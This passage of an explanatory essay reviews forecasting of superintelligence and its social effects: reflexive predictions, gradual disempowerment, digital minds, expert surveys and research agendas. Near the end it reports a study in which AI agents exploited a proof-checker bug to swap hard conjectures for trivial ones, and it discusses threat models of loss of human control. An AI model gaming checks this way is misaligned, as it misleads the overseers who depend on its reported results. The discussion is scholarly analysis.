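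### Who gains from the predictions

Some critics think predictions about superintelligence serve mainly to gain influence. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of politics or corporate power. They argue that prominent figures who make alarming claims gain attention, political power and investment, while regulators neglect present problems such as society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure. Grba (2025) is harsher, arguing in *Insidious Imaginaries* that institutes that lean towards the industry help it spread speculation about AI. Predictions that superintelligence is inevitable could also help AI companies, because opponents who believe them have less reason to resist.

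The review by Bareis and colleagues is good evidence that many academic papers leave out the social conditions their scenarios depend on. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a paper's contents don't show why its author wrote it or who profited from it.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was more specific in 2025, accusing Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. UA.News also quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would benefit the laboratories financially because each new model costs more than the last. Anthropic first sold shares to the public eleven days before Amodei's second essay, raising $81.3 billion. The shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the essay, though a broker had also recommended them that day.

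The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI openly and much of the public distrusts the industry. He thinks business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. Some people who warn about AI have no obvious commercial reason to. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Opponents of a slowdown can have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, who rejects the case for slowing down, runs Nvidia, which would probably sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models.

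A prediction can be true even if the company making it has an interest in people believing it. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, and people have to judge the company's reasons instead. The details of a proposed law are better evidence of regulatory capture than the warning is. Amodei wants his rules to cover only companies with the most powerful models or something close to them, but he leaves the threshold to regulators. A low threshold would burden small competitors, as one would expect if Sacks's accusation were right. If the threshold were high, the rules would mainly affect Anthropic and a few others.

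The pauses are slight evidence against inevitability, since they show that a leading company can stop for a short time. Stopping for longer would be harder unless its rivals stopped too, and an agreement to stop together might break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

### What conditional forecasts solve

Conditional forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues recommend to policymakers, remove part of the reflexivity problem. In the example of the government that acts at 0.2, no single probability is correct once announced, but a forecaster can truthfully say that the probability of an accident is 0.4 without strict rules and 0.1 with them. Both figures hold whatever the government decides, because she is no longer predicting its decision. Anyone who wants a single overall probability must still estimate how likely the government is to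 act, and publishing that estimate may change the likelihood.

Publication can also change what happens under each condition. Suppose companies hear the figure of 0.4 and voluntarily take more care, so that the probability without strict rules falls to 0.3. The published figure is now too high, and the forecaster has to look for one that stays correct after people have heard it, as Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster did. If rival companies respond by racing instead, the figure will be too low.

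Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If the government imposes the rules, nobody will observe how many accidents would have happened without them. A forecaster who wanted the rules could therefore say 0.6 instead of 0.4, and if she persuaded the government, no later event would directly test her figure.

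## Judging whether a predicted society is a good one

Even if a forecaster overcame all these difficulties and described the society of 2100 completely and correctly, two readers who accepted every detail might still disagree about whether it was a good one. Suppose that people are rich, healthy and content, AI systems make every important decision, from interest rates to criminal sentences, and nobody can reverse this. One reader approves because poverty has ended, while the other objects that people no longer govern themselves. Better data would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

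The usual words for good and bad outcomes don't settle the dispute either. Extinction is the easiest to rule out, since people are still alive. It is harder to say whether they are in control. They take no part in the decisions and cannot overrule them, but they may get the results they want, and someone who cares mainly about results might consider that enough control.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) discusses three reasons for valuing political participation: it brings more information into decisions, it makes many people's interests count, and it may be good in itself. A superintelligence might already have the information and predict people's preferences well enough to serve them without a vote. Participation could still be good in itself, but Bostrom and colleagues allow that people might come to find it perverse to want a say once their interventions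 only made things worse.

Disempowerment is relative to the power people had before. Most people today have almost no say over interest rates, so as individuals they would lose little if a machine set them. But they would lose the ability to join together and remove whoever sets the rates. Disempowerment also depends on which decisions count as important. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. Such people might accept a machine that set interest rates but not one that decided whom they married.

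Lock-in is a state of society that, once reached, is very hard to change for a very long time. The test case fits this definition, but lock-in isn't always bad. Many people would gladly make the abolition of slavery permanent, though the European powers of 1700, given the same chance, might have made slavery permanent. How harmful irreversibility is therefore depends on how likely it is that a society has overlooked a serious wrong, and on what exactly is permanent. If the AI systems could notice and correct a wrong, it would not have to last, even if people could not replace their rulers.

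These people are flourishing if a good life is just one that feels good, but they may not be if it also takes achievement or running one's own affairs. Their contentment could also be a product of persuasion. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If such a system existed, the fact that people had agreed to hand over power and were still happy about it would be poor evidence that doing so was in their interests.

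### How institutions could stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Governments need workers to tax and officials to carry out orders, companies need staff, and people produce culture. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them, much as governments that live on oil revenue can ignore taxpayers. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch, which changes what people want.

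These changes reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, because many systems would serve companies and ministries rather than the people those institutions are supposed to serve. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

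If they are right, institutions that no longer needed people would gain nothing from keeping them rich. People in the test case would therefore stay rich only if the AI systems aimed to keep them rich, or enforced a law requiring it that nobody could repeal. Someone who would welcome the test case if it lasted might still oppose trying to reach it, because people would have no way to respond if those arrangements failed even slightly.

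In a LessWrong comment on the essay, one critic expected power to end up with a few people rather than with none, because companies run by AI would still have shareholders who collected the profits. The critic asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which power passed to AI systems whose values no human endorsed. One possible reply is that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. But the history of monarchy also supports the critic, since Charles I and Louis XVI lost their power to armed opponents who then beheaded them, and James II fled an invasion. Even if the critic is right, people who own no shares have little reason to feel reassured.

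Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask whether they were losing control and what to do about it. A commenter answered that advisers that follow people's wishes don't necessarily make them wiser. Someone may want a secure future and also want nobody to question his beliefs, and an adviser that respects the second wish may leave him without a secure future. The loss of control might be limited. In a calculation quoted in the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposes that AI systems with aims of their own hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and use all of it to influence the long-term future, while people hold 99 per cent and use a tenth of it that way. The AI systems then have 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent, of the influence. But their share would stay at 9 per cent only if the resources people invested grew as fast as those the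 AI systems invested.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This is a strong argument for letting the AI make every important decision, but it does little to justify making that arrangement irreversible. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the problem. People could then delegate everything and still take back control. It would matter who had the right to correct the AI, because if only a ministry could, everyone else would still be unable to take back control.

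Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, others to organise against them, and some to resist simply because they feel pushed. If enough people expected the technology to arrive, the upheaval might even come before it.

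He is probably right that the path would not be smooth. But strikes and mass disobedience work because employers need workers and governments need people to obey. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will lose this leverage, so resistance would be much more effective early on.

### Minds that nobody counted

The test case covers the welfare of people but not of the AI systems. If any of those systems have experiences, their welfare may matter too. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, for example because they contain mistreated sentient minds. People could easily commit it without noticing, because a mind inside a processor has no face or voice to arouse sympathy, and developers may create great numbers of agents as a by-product of training one. It may also be unclear what would harm a mind so unlike an animal's.

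Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the vast majority of minds that ever exist will be digital, because digital minds may be very easy to copy. They estimate that the stars within reach could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ digital ones.

Whether a society is good could depend on numbers like these. Suppose the test case contains 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 8 on a scale where zero is neither good nor bad, and a trillion digital minds, each slightly below zero at −0.1. The people contribute 80 billion and the digital minds −100 billion, so the total is negative. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the digital minds feel anything, their expected contribution falls to −10 billion and the expected total is positive. With 100 trillion digital minds, the expected total is negative even at a 10 per cent chance. Similarly, enough slightly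 happy digital minds could outweigh a miserable human population.

Many philosophers deny that the welfare of different minds can be added up like this. But they would still have to decide whether a society could be good if its comforts depended on a trillion unhappy servants.

Digital minds recognised as persons could also end human control by outvoting humans. If each copy had a vote, a single digital citizen whose copies doubled every day could outnumber 100 million human voters in 27 days. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people who could afford copies buy elections. One remedy they mention is to make copies share the original's vote, so that copying brings no political advantage.

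### What a single number hides

Judged by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces for sale or public use, the test case would look like a great success. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world GDP rose to about $6 quadrillion, roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 level depending on how prices are compared, 5 per cent of it would be enough to pay every person then alive $40,000 a year. But GDP would be the same if nobody received any of that money. Dividing GDP by the population doesn't help, because someone must first decide who counts. Six quadrillion dollars is about $790,000 each for 7.6 billion people, but only about $6,000 each if a trillion digital minds are counted too.

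A "probability of doom" depends on similar choices. Suppose two forecasters both give a 5 per cent chance to extinction, 30 per cent to the test case and 65 per cent to a future in which people keep control. If one counts only extinction as doom and the other also counts permanent loss of control, the first will report 5 per cent and the second 35 per cent. Their answers differ only because they define doom differently. Surveys that ask experts how good or bad the outcome will be have the same problem.

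The debate over Kulveit's essay is a similar case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the risks from gradual disempowerment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on the essay gives roughly 40 per cent to "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy". Since the commenter combines two outcomes that the first estimate separates, nobody can tell from these figures how much the two disagree.

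### Telling a superintelligence what to want

Even if people agreed on what makes a society good, they might be unable to explain it to a superintelligence. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that people can make an AI follow their instructions and asks whether any instructions would be good enough. A superintelligence would have options that people cannot imagine, so he can't give direct examples. Instead, he imagines that ants have managed to align humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs from the point of view of these humans.

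In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. When a disease kills the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because nobody told them to study the world. Other humans get a reward for killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and would not understand it if the humans explained.

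More cautious instructions prevent the farms but also much of the help. Humans allowed only to give information cannot explain infection to an ant. If they are allowed to act only in ways that ants recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal.

In the sixth memoir, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may change it, but the humans may do anything else to protect it. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to that end, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. The test case is similar, with people in place of the ants. The ants are safe, but they never get to live on other planets in slightly different hills, which they might have liked.

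The last memoir describes a council of humans who try to work out what ants would want if the ants understood everything that humans understand. The council puts some ants on spaceships that travel near the speed of light, without being sure the ants would have wanted this. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant. The council could decide to maximise the ants' pleasure instead, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

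The comparison is fair only if a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants. Hanson's reply to Vinge about goldfish applies here too, since people can think abstractly and ants apparently can't. A superintelligence might be able to explain its options well enough that people, given time and help, could choose among them. Conitzer takes this possibility seriously but sees no reason to be confident that people could eventually understand everything important. He also thinks that many alignment researchers have a less extreme kind of AI in mind, and that their methods may suit that kind.

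If there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence could perhaps discover them without instructions, but people might not like what it finds. Conitzer asks whether they would accept a discovery that the right thing to do is to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

### How demanding a very good future is

The "Better Futures" essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, examine how much better humanity could do than merely survive. One of them, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), treats the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one.

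If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the future would then achieve 10 per cent of what it could, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, and so would raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent (*Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*). *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) concludes that work on survival and work on Flourishing have roughly similar priority, since Flourishing offers more to gain and gets less attention but is probably harder to improve.

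The essays make a near-best future, or "eutopia", look hard to reach by treating its value as a product of many factors, each above 0 and at most 1. If the test case scored 1 each for health and wealth but 0.1 each for self-government and its treatment of digital minds, it would have only 1 per cent of the possible value. Averaging the same scores would give 55 per cent. This conclusion therefore depends largely on the choice to multiply, which needs its own defence.

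*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that a product of such factors can never be negative, even though a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one. It adds that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ times as much as the best one. Work on flourishing, even if it almost never succeeded, would then probably matter more than work on survival. People will disagree about whether this is a reason to change their priorities or to distrust the model.

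A future with only a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible one could still be wonderful. A contribution to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* explains that a world like ours without its harm and pain might achieve very little of what is possible, but its joys would be real. Even if only a few of the possible outcomes are good, a good one can be likely when people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Unlike aircraft designers, who could agree on whether a machine had flown, people who want a better society have no agreed test of success.

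MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that no one may be able to improve Flourishing. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself to a near-best future, rather than for a detailed ideal now. This avoids much of the danger of choosing the wrong ideal. But people would still need some idea of what good guidance looks like, and could again disagree about the test case. Some would say that a society that has lost the power to change course cannot be a viatopia, while others would say that a wise AI would guide it better than people could.

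### Directions without a destination

Bostrom and colleagues try to give advice that people with different values could all accept. They take the weight X that a person now gives some aim, such as economic equality, and ask what weight she should give it in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring. The answer is a function, f_Y(X). They call this a "vector field" because it assigns a direction of change to each starting point without setting one endpoint for everyone.

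A poor state that gives 0.1 per cent of its income in foreign aid achieves little more than one that gives nothing. If a state were so rich that 0.1 per cent could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving that much instead of nothing would make an enormous difference, while raising it to 10 per cent might hardly matter. So both generous people and fairly selfish ones have reason to care less about how generous the powerful are on average, and more about making sure that their generosity is not zero. Bostrom and colleagues call this small but nonzero generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

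They derive other recommendations in the same way. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of superintelligence, so she should share the benefits. Policymakers should also prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, avoid needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power, and keep the ability to revise laws and norms that no longer fit.

We can use this approach to find improvements to the test case without deciding whether the society it describes is good. If some people want to govern themselves, the AI systems could give them a territory with almost no loss to everyone else. Even someone who thought the society was already excellent would have little reason to object, unless the people in the territory might build something dangerous.

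The approach is less useful to someone who gives a particular value no weight. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares slightly about animals and eventually restricts factory farming as the economy grows. A planner who didn't care about animals would never restrict it, however rich the economy became. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if superintelligence had different implications for every ideology, f would be just a lookup table with a separate entry for each ideology.

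*Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* finds the purpose of the paper unclear. The list of recommendations is openly incomplete, and readers cannot tell what share of the important ones it contains. The recommendations can also conflict, but the list does not assign them weights. One is to stabilise the world, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or a single world authority, if a failure of cooperation would otherwise bring catastrophe. Either measure might prevent a disaster but could also create the kind of lock-in that makes people uneasy about the test case.

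## How past forecasts have fared, and agendas for better forecasting

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of their forecasts are old enough to check. Most are about what machines will be able to do, and very few are precise enough about wages, governments or daily life for anyone to tell whether they came true.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and, according to Sarma and colleagues, could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. If they always did this, their dates would be worthless, because the dates would not reflect anything that happened in AI. But the data are limited, and most early predictions were informal, with vague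 targets that nobody tracked.

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the computing capacity of the brain. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2014 study of famous AI predictions as part of the evidence that algorithms, data and training methods matter too. By contrast, some forecasters did not expect AI soon. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and according to *Forecasting Transformative AI*, most of them thought human-level AI would take 50 years or more. That meant 2022 or later, so the majority were not too optimistic.

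A forecast about chess did much better. In a textbook published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most other forecasts of AI did worse because their targets were much less specific. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of ratings, and their target was a point on the same scale. But they could not have predicted from their chart that people would still want to watch human champions.

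### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers belong to a series connected with AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, whose organisers wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. They asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which they defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with one from 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate team's survey from late 2019, which used a slightly looser definition that required machines to do "every or almost every task".

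The table gives the year by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of each event.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Years ahead | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2062 (only people surveyed again in 2019) | 46 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 | not available |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The "years ahead" column does not fit the idea that AI is always about twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2023 answer still falls within the usual 15 to 25 years, but the three earlier answers don't. Researchers were moving their dates earlier, but not steadily. The people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved theirs later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that this could be chance. The survey date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, probably partly because ChatGPT came out between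 those two surveys.

The 69-year gap between the last two dates for 2023 is harder to explain. As a group, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they did not give full automation the same chance until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so such machines could do every job, and full automation by 2047 should be about as likely as the machines themselves.

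In one place, Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between the forecasts for every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) to the time needed for deployment, and in another to the wording of the questions. The wording seems the better explanation, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* presents its milestones for both tasks and occupations as dates when automation becomes feasible. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of software, while "every occupation" makes them think of plumbers and judges. If so, the gap is poor evidence of how long employers would take to adopt the machines. The date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier between the two surveys, so the respondents probably had little firm evidence for either figure. A minister planning pensions would need very different policies for 2047 and 2116.

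Some surveys also ask whether AI's effects will be good or bad. Researchers surveyed in 2019 were significantly optimistic about the effect of human-level machine intelligence on society. Their answers are useful evidence of how researchers felt, but they aren't forecasts that anyone could check.

The 2023 survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts. Online forecasters revise their answers more often. On the platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the platform's definition of AGI is relatively easy to meet. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year should move them now, so when a group keeps revising in one direction, either its old forecasts were too late or its new ones are an overreaction, and it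 is too early to tell which.

### Calibration and thirty-year questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. She can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

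Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to each of ten unrelated events, and none of them happens. If she was right about the chances, the probability of this result was 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the true chance of each event was 20 per cent, it was 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The result is slight evidence for her figures but is compatible with both. A sample of 100 events would be a much better test. She should expect about 10 to happen, and if 20 did, her figures were almost certainly too low.

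A forecaster can build a track record fairly quickly on questions that resolve within a year. Between 2011 and 2015, a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency identified people who forecast such questions much better than others, and they are now known as superforecasters. But a forecaster who answers questions about society in 2056 has to wait thirty years for the first result. Even a hundred of these questions would not be a hundred independent tests, because wages, tax revenue and employment in 2056 may all depend on whether AI progressed quickly. A forecaster who was wrong about that could be wrong about all of them.

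Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, ran an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which people predicted AI systems' scores on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. According to Sarma and colleagues, the systems did far better than most people expected. Superforecasters, who had good records in forecasting world politics, underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, after machine-learning researchers had improved. Metaculus forecasters and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. If the superforecasters' skill did not carry over to test scores a year or two ahead, then predicting test scores well is weak evidence that someone can predict how people will live in 2056.

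Correctly predicting a test score may also be of little help in predicting effects on society. On MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to human experts. Yet research in Denmark, also cited by Sarma and colleagues, found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. Later effects could still be large, since new technologies often take years to show up in economic statistics.

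The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters together with specialists in subjects such as AI to discuss the risk of catastrophe and learn from each other. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. There is no record of resolved long-term forecasts to show whether the superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more than the specialists' knowledge of AI.

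The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about more specific events. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less.

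This question may be settled long before 2040. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof, which they credit to OpenAI, that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. One of the Millennium problems concerns these equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians would have to confirm that the proof is correct and meets the problem's official terms. If they do, the result will favour an expert who forecast 81 per cent over one who forecast 30 per cent by a ratio of 2.7 to 1, which is only modest evidence about their judgement in general. It will be even weaker evidence about whether AI will be the technology of the century, because the panel's phrase does not specify what would have to happen.

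### An agenda from a panel of experts

Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought research on AI forecasting had no agreed direction, so they asked experts what it should study. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting or related work, and 15 took part. The participants proposed questions and methods in writing. The organisers merged duplicates, grouped the items and sent the list back for discussion. Twelve participants then scored each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

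The participants gave the highest average score for importance, 4.62, to the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress with historical data or near-term results. The question of how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers scored 4.54. These scores are a reasonable guide to what the participants considered important, but small differences between them are not meaningful. Only eight people scored the question about validation, and the standard error of their average is about 0.26, three times the gap between the two scores.

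One proposal is to break a vague target into parts that are easier to forecast. For example, a forecaster could predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, from the size of the largest AI model and the size of the largest cleaned dataset. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested 1 January 2021 as a possible date for the prediction. A single accurate prediction would not show that the approach works, because it could be a lucky guess. Researchers could instead try the approach on forty tests over several years, writing down each prediction in advance. They would have good evidence that it works if its errors were usually smaller than those of people who guessed the scores directly and those of a line drawn through past scores.

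The answer would concern test scores, though, and the participants were less interested in going beyond them. They rated the question of whether to focus on AI systems' capabilities or their impact at 3.42 for importance and 2.69 for feasibility, both below average. The importance scores varied unusually widely, so some participants probably cared about the question a great deal. The low feasibility score is understandable, because impact is harder to measure than capability. But if the field studies mainly what it can measure, its forecasts may improve without ever covering what governments need to know.

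Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest an easy way to reduce this danger. Researchers could show policymakers and executives old technological forecasts and ask which would have helped them make a better decision. If a minister says that an accurate forecast of the number of typists would have changed what she did, but an accurate forecast of computer speed in 1990 would not have, researchers learn something about what to forecast next. Her answer would be more reliable if she also named the decision, since almost anyone would say in retrospect that more information would have helped.

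### RAND's plan for testing forecasts

Sarma and colleagues wrote their agenda as a request for proposals, with tasks for governments, companies, universities and charities. They start with the models behind the most influential forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, for example, relies largely on comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, and then estimates when someone could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, but analyses using newer trends give a date around 2030. Small teams build such models, and outsiders seldom check them systematically.

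In adversarial validation, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, independent researchers would rebuild a model, change its assumptions one at a time and look for situations in which its predictions fail. Others would build rival models with a different structure. This could show that a predicted date depends almost entirely on one doubtful number, but not that a model is right, because every model in use might leave out the same thing.

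To get more results to learn from, Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would track which kinds of forecaster did best and give those people more weight on longer-term questions, though Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to extend such weights to questions decades away. The tournaments would still be worth running, since a regulator deciding next year what to test would benefit from a good one-year forecast. Participants in the 2020 study had been less enthusiastic about forecasting tournaments, rating their importance at only 2.99 on average.

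Many of these short-term questions would depend on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems and soon stop being useful. Developers may train on the test questions, or tune a system until it does well on one test without improving at anything else. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of them before. Sarma and colleagues therefore want independent organisations to keep writing new tests. Their example of a test that should last much longer than most was FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but the revised report by Genewein and colleagues already lists it among the tests on which models are fast approaching human level.

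The RAND agenda's most relevant proposal for society is to model diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to measure how companies adopt AI tools and how the tools affect productivity, then model the obstacles to adoption in each industry. They want economists and people who study organisations to take part, because computer scientists dominate AI forecasting and have little training in how economies change.

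IDx-DR, the AI system that screens for diabetic eye disease, would be a good test case for models of technology diffusion. Researchers could give a model only what people knew in 2018, when the system was authorised: its accuracy, its likely price, how clinics were paid and how many patients missed their appointments. The model should then predict how few diabetic patients would have an AI screening over the next five years. Since the modellers would already know the result, they would also have to predict the spread of a newer system, such as Microsoft's diagnostic system, and wait to see if they were right. Success on several medical systems, and then on legal or accounting software the model was not built for, would be much better evidence than a good fit to past data.

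Sarma and colleagues also propose monitoring signs of rapid change, such as the number of experiments that AI agents run or the share of approved code they write. They suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August 2026 is hard to compare with that threshold because it counts work done under high-level human supervision and covers only one company, which produced the figure itself. A common definition would make such figures easier to compare, but companies would still have a reason to keep them private if a high figure might lead to regulation.

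Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI comes very soon, most of this agenda won't matter, because the work would not be finished in time. They think it is still worth starting, because lacking forecasting tools when they are needed would be much worse than building ones that turn out to be unnecessary.

### DeepMind's four pathways beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence. They describe four pathways, which could operate at the same time.

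| Pathway | How it would work | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computation, more data and larger models | Good text may run out this decade, and money, chips and energy may not keep up |
| New paradigms | Researchers replace today's methods with very different ones | Nobody can say in advance what the new methods will need |
| Groups of AI systems | Many AGI systems work together, as people do in companies and markets | Coordination takes effort, copies may be too alike to benefit from teamwork, and false beliefs may spread |
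| Recursive improvement | AI systems speed up research on AI | Feedback may not keep pace, physical experiments take time, and discoveries get harder |

Each friction has possible remedies. For example, AI systems could produce new training data in simulations, although models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. Governments might also slow progress on any pathway after an accident or a public backlash, unless competition between countries pushed them to speed it up. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know how large any of these effects will be. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to level off before AGI, or to pass it fairly smoothly, than to stop exactly at human level.

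Forecasters also struggle to get reliable feedback. In one study, AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Anyone who looked only at the number of conjectures "proved" would have seen rapid progress and judged a forecast of it correct, even though agents had swapped hard problems for trivial ones. Such mistakes will be harder to catch once AI systems produce work that no person can check quickly.

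Another of their open questions is whether training on human writing confines AI systems to human concepts. If so, a system might work much faster and remember much more than people, yet never arrive at an idea as new as gravity once was. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a model on as much text as today's models use, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton onwards, and doubt that it could work out general relativity. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test that starts from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

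If a system passed Hassabis's test, and no later physics had leaked into its training data, this would be strong evidence that it isn't confined to human concepts. A failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1905 than today's models train on, and the system might simply have had too little to learn from. To check this, researchers could train a second model on an equally small amount of modern text, including physics textbooks, and see whether it could use general relativity. If it could, lack of data would be a less likely explanation for the first model's failure. Even then, the result would apply only to one kind of model trained in one way.

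Genewein and colleagues also want forecasters to build models that connect computation, capability and economic effects. Forecasters could run many versions to look for measurable thresholds that separate one scenario from another, then update the models with new data. This could make it clearer when a forecast had gone wrong. But it requires reliable figures for the link between capability and economic effects, which forecasters know least about. The rest of the agenda is mostly about technology. Genewein and colleagues assume that researchers will make AI systems safe enough, and they leave most effects on society to others, though they call for much more work on those effects.

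### Whether better capability forecasts would help

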